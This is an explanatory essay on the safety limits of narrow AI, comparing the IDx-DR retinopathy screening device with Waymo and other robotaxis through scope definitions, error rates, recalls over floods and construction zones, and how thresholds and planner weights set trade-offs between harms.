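# Safety guardrails for narrow AI in medical diagnosis and automated driving, and what a bounded scope leaves open

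## What a diagnostic classifier and a driving system do

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that its maker builds for one task in a stated setting. A diagnostic classifier takes a medical image or measurement and reports whether the patient shows signs of a particular condition. A driving system, which regulators call an automated driving system or ADS, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Each has a scope, meaning the task, users and conditions for which someone has declared the product fit. A classifier that screens eyes for diabetes may not be used to test for glaucoma, and a robotaxi may not carry passengers on roads or in weather it wasn't designed for. Makers add guardrails, which are limits, checks or monitors separate from the main model that can block or change its output. Regulators in medicine and road transport rely heavily on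 scope when they let these products into use, but how much a scope improves safety depends on what the software does within it.

### From a photograph to a referral

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, screens for diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to give a result without a clinician reading the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system works and the maker-funded trial behind the FDA's decision.

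A member of the clinic's staff with four hours of training and no previous experience in eye photography takes two pictures of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc and the other on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. A program on the clinic's computer sends the four images to a remote server, where an algorithm checks that they show enough of the retina and that focus, colour balance and exposure are adequate. If not, the operator tries again. After three failures, the patient gets eyedrops that widen the pupils, and the operator has three more attempts. About 65% of the trial's participants passed this check on the first round, and 24% needed the drops.

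Images that pass go on to the diagnostic algorithm. Separate detectors search for the lesions that a retina specialist would look for: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits called exudates. Most of these detectors are convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from labelled examples. Another algorithm combines their outputs into a single result for the patient, using an operating threshold, the score above which a classifier reports a case as positive. For example, if the threshold were 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, patients at 0.61 and 0.99 would get the same positive report, while a patient at 0.59 would get a negative one. The choice of threshold also determines which kind of error the device will make more often. IDx set it before the trial, and an outside contractor locked the software so that the company could not access it until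 the data were final.

The clinic receives one of two disease reports. A positive report directs the patient to an eye care professional, and a negative one recommends another screening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). "Positive" means that at least one eye has either swelling of the central retina or retinopathy at level 35 or above on the ETDRS scale, the standard grading scheme in eye research.

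Some patients get neither report because their images never pass the quality check. According to the FDA's summary of its decision, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, these patients should be sent to an eye care provider if the drops have not helped, since they may have sight-threatening disease. In the trial, 10 of the 33 participants whose images never passed had more than mild retinopathy.

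### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. To measure both, Abràmoff and colleagues needed an independent assessment of every participant, so professional photographers took wider and better images, which three expert readers at a reading centre graded. Of the participants, 819 had both a grading and a disease report from the device.

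| Reading centre's verdict | Device: detected | Device: not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No or mild disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |
| Total | 238 | 581 | 819 |

Sensitivity was 173/198, or 87.4%, and specificity was 556/621, or 89.5%. The device missed disease in 25 people, who in everyday use would have gone home with a negative report. It also flagged 65 people who had mild disease or none, and they would have gone to a specialist.

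A patient with a positive report wants to know the chance that it is right. In the IDx-DR trial that chance was 173/238, or 73%, but it depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. The trial had recruited extra high-risk patients, and 24% of the participants in the table had the disease. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes AEYE-DS, a newer rival that needs one photograph per eye. The paper, which comes from the device's maker, reports a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91% in the first of three trials. Both figures are higher than those of IDx-DR, yet only 60% of the positive reports were right, because just 12.3% of the participants had the disease. At that prevalence, IDx-DR with the same software would flag about 107 of the 123 patients in every 1,000 who had the disease and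 about 92 of the 877 who did not, so only 54% of its positive reports would be right.

### One second of driving

A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second. In that time, a typical driving system completes its full computation cycle ten times or more.

A car is driving down a street where a delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead, with a cyclist between the van and the car. The car's cameras record colour and shape, its lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and its radar measures speed from the reflections of radio waves. Most systems also match these measurements against a detailed map to work out where the car is. Recognition software then identifies a stationary van 35 metres ahead and a cyclist 20 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres per second close to the kerb. Prediction software estimates what each might do next, such as a 70% chance that the cyclist swings out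 around the van and a 30% chance that she stops behind it. The planner generates candidate paths for the car and scores them for collision risk, traffic rules, comfort and progress. Here, slowing down and staying behind the cyclist might score best. The controller converts the chosen path into a steering angle and a brake pressure. A tenth of a second later, the process starts again with new measurements of what the cyclist did.

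At 50 km/h, the car needs about 14 metres to stop with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared. If the software recognises the cyclist half a second late, the car travels about 7 metres further before it starts to brake.

The driving system differs from the eye device mainly because it runs in a loop, so its actions affect what it senses next. A classifier's report doesn't change the retina, but when a driving system slows the car, the cyclist may move into the gap, and the scene the sensors measure next depends partly on the system's last action. Small errors can therefore compound, though the system also gets many chances to correct them. It runs ten cycles a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each step.

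The sequence above describes a modular system, in which separate components pass results to one another in a form that engineers can read. If the car brakes unnecessarily, they can check whether the recognition software reported an object that was not there or the planner responded too strongly to a real one. However, each handover discards information, such as a cyclist's glance over her shoulder when the list entry records only "cyclist, 5 metres per second".

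An end-to-end system replaces most or all of the chain with one neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or control commands. Its developers train the whole network on the quality of the driving, so it can learn to use the glance if glances help. But there may be no object list to inspect when something goes wrong, and testing shifts from the components to the whole system's behaviour. Many real designs fall between the two, such as a large network that also outputs recognised objects so that a separate check can use them.

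Training methods vary as well. In its *Unaudited Financial Results for the Quarter Ended 30 September 2026* (2026), the Chinese robotaxi company Pony AI described a second stage of training that uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with scored outcomes) in simulated traffic. The company credits this stage with taking its software past the limits of human driving data, but the filing gives no test results to support the claim.

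Diagnostic classifiers can also be modular or end to end. IDx-DR is modular because it uses lesion detectors, whereas a single network that maps a photograph directly to a score would be end to end.

### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers use "hazard" for a potential source of harm and "risk" for the combination of how likely the harm is and how severe. A negative report for a patient who has retinopathy is a hazard. In the IDx-DR trial, this happened to 25 of 819 people, or about 31 per 1,000. Most of them had moderate disease. Judged by the photographs, 38 participants had sight-threatening retinopathy, and the device caught 37. One miss among 819 people is about 12 per 10,000. If one in ten of those 12 lost vision before the next examination (an invented figure), the risk from such misses would be roughly one case of vision loss per 10,000 people screened. The device did somewhat worse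 when the reference standard also included a three-dimensional scan of the retina, missing 4 of 51 sight-threatening cases.

The same distinction applies to driving, where a count of crashes alone does not measure risk. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Waymo also put more cars on the road over that period. Of the 186 crashes it had reported for 2026 by early October, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped, and more than 80% caused no apparent injury. Measuring risk would require the distance driven and a breakdown of crashes by severity.

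### Degrees of automation

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the scale of driving automation that the car industry and most regulators use. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but a person is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 up, the machine does all the driving, and only these products count as driving systems here. A Level 3 system may need a person to take over, so someone must stay available. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so it needs no such person within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its makers designed it for. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4. A Level 5 system would work wherever a human could drive, but nobody sells one.

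Medicine has no numbered scale of similar standing, but its products also range from help to replacement. Some software only marks a suspicious spot on a scan, and a radiologist decides what it is. Triage software goes further by influencing which scans a doctor reads first. Muoio's *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* mentions a Viz.ai product that looks for signs of stroke in CT images and highlights those that may need more attention. A doctor still reads the scans, but a stroke that the software misses may wait in the queue.

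IDx-DR and AEYE-DS issue a report that no clinician checks against the image. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) says "autonomous" applies only at the point of care, where the device sorts patients for referral and does not make a final diagnosis. This is true of positive reports, because a specialist then examines the patient. In everyday use, a patient with a negative report may not see a specialist until the next screening, so a miss like the 25 in the trial could go unnoticed for a year.

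### Who lets the products into use

*FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the three main routes by which a medical device reaches the market in the United States. Most AI devices get 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. IDx-DR took this route, and later products can cite it as the comparison device when they seek 510(k) clearance. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to supply clinical evidence. In the European Union, makers of most diagnostic software need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, before they may apply the CE mark and sell the product.

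Vehicles do not need federal approval before they are sold in the United States. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can later investigate defects and require a recall. A vehicle that cannot meet a standard needs an exemption. The Los Angeles Times reported that one such exemption opened the way for Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in its purpose-built robotaxis. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless service.

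Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. UN rules for fully automated vehicles were adopted in June 2026, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald. They include UN Regulation No. 185, under which the parties to a 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals.

### The present scale

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, with decisions up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The agency cautions that the list is not comprehensive. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) divides the total into 1,553 clearances, 40 De Novo decisions and 21 premarket approvals. Although both titles use "approved" for all the devices, the term strictly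 applies only to those with premarket approval, about one in 77. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the entries.

China and the United States together had 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, more than double the year before, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by AFP. Pony AI said it had 2,768 on 30 September 2026. The latest figure for Waymo's fleet is unofficial. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cited a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. UA.News, in *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, reported that Waymo was providing more than half a million paid rides a week in 15 cities as of September.

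## Scope: intended use and the operational design domain

A medical device's scope is defined by its intended use. This is the maker's legal statement of what the device is for, who uses it, on whom and where. For a driving system, the operational design domain (ODD) defines the scope.

### A statement of intended use

Under US regulations, a device's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from the label, advertising and what sales staff tell customers. If a company gets clearance for software that measures tumours and then advertises it as a way to diagnose them, it has changed the intended use even though the software is the same.

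The statement that the FDA authorised for IDx-DR, the eye-screening device, is two sentences long and fixes four things.

| Element | What the statement permits |
|---|---|
| Task | Automatic detection of more than mild diabetic retinopathy |
| User | Health care providers |
| Patients | Adults with diagnosed diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy |
| Equipment | The Topcon NW400 retinal camera |

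This scope excludes patients already diagnosed with retinopathy and clinics that use a different camera, even one that takes better pictures. When the FDA announced its decision, it also warned against using the system to screen pregnant patients, whose retinopathy can progress very quickly, and patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters.

### A written ODD

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", according to a 2018 SAE International definition reproduced by ASAM, a standards body for automotive testing. These conditions include geographic, weather and time-of-day limits, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

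ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), is the main international standard for specifying an ODD. It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, signs and other fixed things), environment (weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). The standard drew on a British specification, Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). According to BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025), the British document now serves as guidance on applying ISO 34503.

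The 2020 version includes the ODD of a real trial that the Capri project ran off-road in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. These are the ODD's main entries.

| Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Type of area | Shared space only; no public roads |
| Surface type | Segmented (such as concrete slabs) or uniform (such as asphalt); not loose |
| Surface damage | Cracks and swells; not potholes or ruts |
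| Surface condition | Wet; snow and standing water in "small depths only"; not icy or flooded |
| Wind | Up to 15 metres per second |
| Rainfall | Up to 10 mm per hour |
| Snowfall | Light or moderate |
| Light | Day, night, cloud and artificial light |
| Others in the area | Vulnerable road users, animals and non-motorised traffic |

Some of these limits are much less exact than they look. The table gives no number for "small depths" of standing water. Khastgir distinguishes flooding from standing water by cause. A road floods when water arrives faster than the drains can remove it, while standing water collects in a dip. But a vehicle's camera records the same brown surface in both cases. The document also describes the Capri ODD in text, which omits both the depth limit on standing water and any mention of flooding. An engineer working from the text might therefore not make the vehicle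 stop at a deep pool, as the table requires.

The rainfall limit has a similar problem. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so the specification requires the writer of an ODD to state the period and area over which the intensity applies. The Capri entry gives neither. An hour with 8 mm of rain is within the limit on average, but if all of it falls in ten minutes, the rate during those minutes is 48 mm per hour.

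A plain checklist also cannot record that one limit depends on another. ISO gives the example of a system that may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Text or a formal language with conditions can express that rule.

Leaving an exclusion or limit out of an ODD widens its scope. Under the ISO standard, a developer who includes a zone in the ODD also includes everything inside it that they don't explicitly exclude. A developer who permits "rain" without a limit has also permitted a cloudburst. Similarly, an adult with diabetes and an unrelated eye condition falls within IDx-DR's intended use statement unless a warning excludes that condition.

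ISO lets the manufacturer decide where the boundary lies, but regulators may also influence the decision. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expanded ODD for Waymo's service on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The company then asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan to go with it.

### Declared, trained on, tested and met

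By declaring a scope, a maker promises that its product will work under certain conditions. A buyer cannot tell from the scope which conditions were in the training data, which ones the maker tested, or which ones the product will meet in use.

Suppose a company runs a driverless shuttle whose ODD permits rain of up to 10 mm per hour, by day and by night. Most of its training data comes from a dry city, and the rest from a winter project elsewhere. The table compares five conditions for this hypothetical shuttle.

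| Condition | Declared | In training data | Tested | Met in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at 2 mm/h, day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rain at 8 mm/h, day | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rain at 8 mm/h, night | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Snow | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rain at 30 mm/h | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Moderately heavy rain at night should worry the company most, because it has promised that the shuttle can cope and passengers will ride in those conditions, but neither the training data nor the tests support that promise. In the same rain by day, the shuttle still has to generalise from lighter rain, but the company has checked whether it does. The software was trained on snow, but the company has chosen not to rely on that training.

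Rain at 30 mm per hour appears under "tested" although the ODD excludes it. Testing excluded conditions is good practice. ISO recommends tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and beyond it, where the system should not start or should stop safely. Passing the tests beyond the ODD is evidence that the shuttle will not drive through a storm, but not that it could handle one.

The standard distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which covers the conditions that may arise where a company plans to deploy the system, and the current operational domain, which covers the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The target domain often includes conditions outside the ODD. For example, a city may have storms that the shuttle was not designed to handle, so the shuttle needs a fallback, which is what a system does when it cannot continue safely.

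A yes-or-no table also doesn't show how often each condition occurs. A clinic may test only patients within scope, but if disease is less common among them than it was in the IDx-DR trial, a positive report is less reliable. The inputs can also look different. A difference between the development data and the data encountered in use, called a distribution shift, can reduce a classifier's accuracy at a new hospital even when the intended use covers it.

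### Keeping a product inside its scope

Geography is the easiest limit to enforce because the car continuously computes its own position and can check it against the map without interpreting the scene. A robotaxi company draws a geofence, a boundary on the digital map, and the routing software offers no trips that cross it. The company can also remove a single road or ramp from the map.

Weather limits are harder to enforce because weather moves. According to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), Waymo monitors forecasts, alerts and live conditions, and may pause service during intense rain or when flash floods are possible. The vehicle also has to compare its surroundings with the ODD, and ISO asks for enough warning to act before it leaves the ODD. The system can then ask a person to take over, bring the vehicle to a stable stop,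 or continue in a reduced mode, perhaps at lower speed. A developer may also set a time allowance, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain, so that a short shower would not stop every vehicle in a city.

In a clinic, people do most of the enforcement. Before taking photographs for IDx-DR, staff must confirm that the patient is an adult with diabetes, has no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, is not pregnant and has none of the listed symptoms. The algorithm receives four images and none of this information, so its quality check will accept a sharp photograph of an ineligible patient. A clinic could program its records system to offer the test only to eligible people, but that check would depend on complete records.

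Because Waymo owns its robotaxis, it can change the permitted area or weather for all of them within a day. A company that sells a device to hundreds of clinics can change the instructions, but depends on staff in each clinic to follow them.

### How products end up outside their scope

Sometimes a system meets a condition that nobody listed, and ISO accepts that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything a vehicle might encounter. Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations. Just ten attributes with four possible values each produce 4¹⁰, or more than a million, combinations. Khastgir advises developers to consider how conditions such as heavy rain and strong wind act together. Developers of products that accept free text cannot even start with a short list of attributes.

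In other cases, the system fails to recognise a condition that is on the list. A rule against driving into closed roads works only if the car can recognise a closed road. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions without recognising the signs, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Statistical checks for unfamiliar inputs can help, but an out-of-scope input, such as a retinal image from a pregnant patient, may look entirely familiar.

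Users can also deliberately use a product outside its scope, which in medicine is called off-label use. US law lets doctors use a legally marketed device for a purpose or patient that its labelling does not cover, because the FDA regulates products and leaves medical practice to the profession. The maker may not promote such a use, but FDA rules have stated since 2021 that a maker's knowledge of off-label use does not by itself change the device's intended use.

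A children's clinic might use IDx-DR on a 15-year-old with diabetes. The device would return its ordinary report without warning the doctor that the intended use covers only adults. The doctor may still have a good reason to use it. If the family lives hours from the nearest eye specialist, the child may otherwise get no eye examination. But the 87% sensitivity came from a trial of adults, so the clinic would need other evidence to know how often the device misses disease in children.

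Robotaxi passengers have less freedom, since they can choose only among destinations the company offers. The closer parallel is the owner of a Level 3 car who tries to switch on the driving system in unsuitable weather. The software can block activation, and ISO's tests outside the operational design domain cover this response.

### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and continued. AccuWeather reported that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. No one was hurt.

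Waymo restricted its service the same day, and four days later its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles with a fifth- or sixth-generation driving system that could operate without a driver. No car had to go to a workshop. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to narrow what it calls the "approved scope of operation", excluding more conditions that raised the risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road.

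Waymo's filing of 6 May included no permanent repair. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the US road safety regulator NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

This looks like a failure of scope because Waymo's remedy was to stop allowing its cars to drive in places and weather where they could meet a flood. The hazard was already known, since the British taxonomy had listed "flooded roadways" as a surface condition in 2020. It is unclear from the filing whether Waymo's earlier scope already excluded flooded roads.

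Even if it had, the car would still have needed to recognize the water ahead as a flood and stop before reaching it. It detected the water and slowed down, but did not stop. According to Waymo, the defect is that on higher-speed roads the vehicle "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be impassable. An entry in the ODD would have prevented this only if the software treated possible floodwater as a reason to leave the ODD and begin a fallback.

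The original failure was therefore in the car's behaviour, though Waymo's scope was also too wide for what its software could do. Narrowing the scope was a sensible emergency measure because the company could do it immediately. With this interim remedy, a car has to make the decision less often, but it is no better at making it.

A rule to stop at any water would create other problems. In early May, a Waymo stalled at water on a street in Austin while human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today. A car that stops in a fast lane may also be hit from behind. But depth is hard to judge from the surface, and water that looks shallow can hide a washed-out road or a strong current. Setting how much water should make the car stop involves a trade-off much like choosing a classifier's operating threshold. A car that stops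 for less water will avoid more floods but block more passable roads.

After the interim remedy, cars could still be on the road when a flood formed, which showed the limits of a boundary based on weather. During storms in Atlanta in May, a Waymo stalled in water that came nearly up to its headlights. A local reporter's ride made repeated attempts to get through flooded streets before leaving her stranded. Waymo then suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). The remedy concerned higher-speed roads, and the reports do not give the streets' speed limits, so these incidents do not prove that it failed on the roads it covered.

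The same thing happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. It paused the remaining service at about 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down on a different street. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the stranded cars caused traffic jams.

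In May, Waymo promised additional software safeguards against flooding. AccuWeather's examples were better operating rules for heavy rain and limits on access to areas where flash floods could occur. Both change where and when the cars drive without changing what a car does when it reaches floodwater.

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones went beyond restricting where its cars could drive. On 18 May, after the Phoenix incidents, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company first restricted freeway driving, as it had restricted driving near floods. In June it installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car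 when it may be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

That repair did not solve the problem. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide and issued a new recall over closed lanes. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall, so in the meantime only the suspension of freeway service kept the cars out of closed freeway lanes.

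## Agency: which decisions remain with the system inside its scope

Agency is the degree to which a system selects actions towards a goal and carries them out without a person's approval. Someone who builds or regulates narrow products might think that agency is a problem only for general AI assistants. The argument would go like this:

1. The makers of a narrow system fix its task.
2. A system with a fixed task makes no choices of its own.
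3. Harms from agency require such choices.
4. So a narrow system needs no safeguards against agency, and ordinary product testing is enough.

Makers fix a narrow system's task in an intended use or an operational design domain, but the system still chooses between actions within that scope. A robotaxi makes about ten such choices a second. It doesn't choose its aims, because the passenger picks the destination and the company decides what counts as good driving. The claim that it makes no "choices of its own" is therefore true only if the phrase means choices of aims. Harms from agency require only choices between actions, since a car can hurt someone by taking a bad path to the right destination.

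The argument is nearly right about an eye-screening device but badly wrong about a robotaxi, although both are narrow systems.

### Generality and autonomy

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity covers the number and difficulty of the subgoals a system has to balance and put in order. Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

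The last two rows of this table give their ratings for a Waymo car and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general assistant that could also operate a computer. The first three rows apply their definitions to simpler products.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier that advises a radiologist | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Autonomous eye-screening device | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
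| Waymo robotaxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The robotaxi is less general than the assistant, but it rates higher on autonomy and efficacy and equally on goal complexity. The assistant dates from 2024, and newer ones would probably rate higher, but that would not lower the robotaxi's ratings. A narrow scope keeps generality low but does not cap autonomy, efficacy or goal complexity.

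The advisory classifier and the screening device differ only in autonomy and could run the same software. A maker who removes the radiologist increases the system's autonomy without changing the code.

The thermostat has a higher efficacy rating than the classifier, even though a missed cancer matters far more than a cold room. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a 3 to any system that has small effects on the physical world without a person in between. A classifier with small effects gets a 2 because people have to act on its output. The researchers describe these ratings as rough heuristics whose weightings may need adjustment, so the ratings are better for comparing kinds of system than for deciding how much testing each one needs.

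Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use a different list, which leaves out generality altogether. They associate four characteristics with increasing agency:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between.
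- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period.

A robotaxi has a lot of agency in how it pursues a goal. Waymo can tell a car to reach an address safely and legally, but nobody at the company specifies where its wheels should go on each street. The car also affects the world directly. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, whereas agentic systems can cause it themselves. But a robotaxi does little long-term planning, because its plans cover only the next few seconds of driving and a route to the end of the trip.

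### The choice inside a classifier

The one important choice between harms in a diagnostic classifier is where to set the operating threshold. Suppose the classifier estimates a probability p that a patient has the disease. Let C_FP be the harm from a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the harm from a miss (a false negative), and count correct reports as causing no harm.

A positive report is wrong if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. A negative report is wrong if the patient has the disease, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The positive report is the cheaper one when

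(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for a positive report is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A patient with a 10% chance of disease should then get a positive report, since its expected harm is 0.9 units, compared with 2.0 for a negative one. If both errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50% and the same patient would get a negative report.

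Medical evidence can inform the judgment of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but can't settle it. A patient who fears blindness might say that a miss is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, which puts the threshold at about 1%. An eye hospital with a long waiting list might say five times, because every false alarm delays treatment for someone else, and that puts it at about 17%. The maker picks one threshold for everyone. Any threshold implies a ratio like these, even if nobody at the company wrote one down. For example, a threshold of 10% implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

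The rule also depends on the probabilities being accurate. Among patients to whom the classifier gives a 10% chance of disease, about 10% should have it. Suppose a developer achieves this in a group where 24% of people have the disease, as in the IDx-DR trial, and a clinic then uses the software on a population where only 12.3% do. If nothing else differs between the groups, a patient at the clinic with a score of 10% has a true probability of about 4.7%. If a miss is treated as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, this patient should get a negative report, but the software would still give the positive report that was correct for the first group.

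The maker still chooses the threshold. For IDx-DR, the company set it before the trial, it applies to every patient, and a regulator can ask for the reasons behind it. The classifier only adds an estimate for each patient. For this kind of product, it is nearly true that a system with a fixed task makes no choices of its own.

Training can make the decision harder to inspect. A developer who wants fewer misses can penalise them more heavily during training instead of changing the threshold. The heavier penalty then affects millions of numbers inside the network, and a regulator who looks only at the threshold won't find it.

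### How a planner ranks paths

A car's planner also compares expected costs, but it has more of them to weigh. In a common design, it adds them up into a total for each candidate path:

total = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × rule-breaking + w₃ × discomfort + w₄ × lost time

The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each kind of cost matters, and the planner selects the path with the lowest total cost. Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist and can either wait or cross the centre line to pass. The numbers in this example are invented.

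| Cost | Weight | Wait | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk (chances in a million) | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Rule-breaking (lines crossed) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Discomfort (0 to 10) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Lost time (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **18** | **20** |

With the weight on lost time set to 1, the car waits. If an engineer raises the weight to 1.5, the penalty for waiting becomes 23 while the penalty for passing stays at 20, so the car passes the cyclist and triples its collision risk. The engineer may have made the change because passengers complained about slow trips, without considering cyclists.

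A maker can rule out some of these trade-offs by forbidding certain paths, however much time they would save. The weights determine the rest, including trade-offs in situations that nobody at the company has imagined. A classifier's threshold differs mainly in that it sets a single trade-off, which the maker can study in advance. A planner trained end to end may have no list of weights to read, but the scores used in training still reward some trade-offs over others.

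### The construction-zone recall

Waymo filed its first recall over freeway construction zones on 17 June 2026. It covered 3,871 cars, all able to drive on freeways without a driver. Freeways were within their scope, so a car that reached a construction zone on one was still inside its geographic boundary.

Waymo blamed poor recognition of the zones, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. In its report, Waymo gives dates for 13 incidents but doesn't say how many had each cause.

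In a simplified planner, either fault can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a truck is braking ahead and staying behind it carries a penalty of 6 points. The car could avoid the truck by driving between the cones into the next lane. The expected penalty for doing so is the software's estimated probability that the lane is a construction zone, multiplied by the penalty for entering one.

| Case | Estimated probability | Penalty | Cost of entering | What the car does |
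|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working as intended | 90% | 20 | 18 | Stays behind the truck |
| Poor recognition | 20% | 20 | 4 | Enters the zone |
| Wrong priority | 90% | 5 | 4.5 | Enters the zone |

A witness could not tell the two failures apart, but they need different repairs. With the penalty at 5 points, the car would enter the construction zone even if it recognized it perfectly. Raising the penalty above 30 points would keep the car out even when recognition is poor. But the car would then also brake behind the truck whenever it estimated a 20% chance of a construction zone, and most of those lanes would be open.

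The software that Waymo installed in June addressed both faults and improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles when the cars may be in a construction zone. Waymo also enabled remote staff to give more help to a car that enters one. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* included a video about a Bay Area couple who said that a Waymo had sped through a construction zone, followed by police.

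If wrong priorities alone caused any of the incidents, the car in that incident detected a construction zone and drove into it because the planner scored the alternative as worse. Its aim would still have been the one Waymo designed, which was to avoid hazards on the way to its destination.

### How cautious to be near a school

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The car was empty because it had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queuing at a stop sign on the other side of the street. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. She reported minor injuries.

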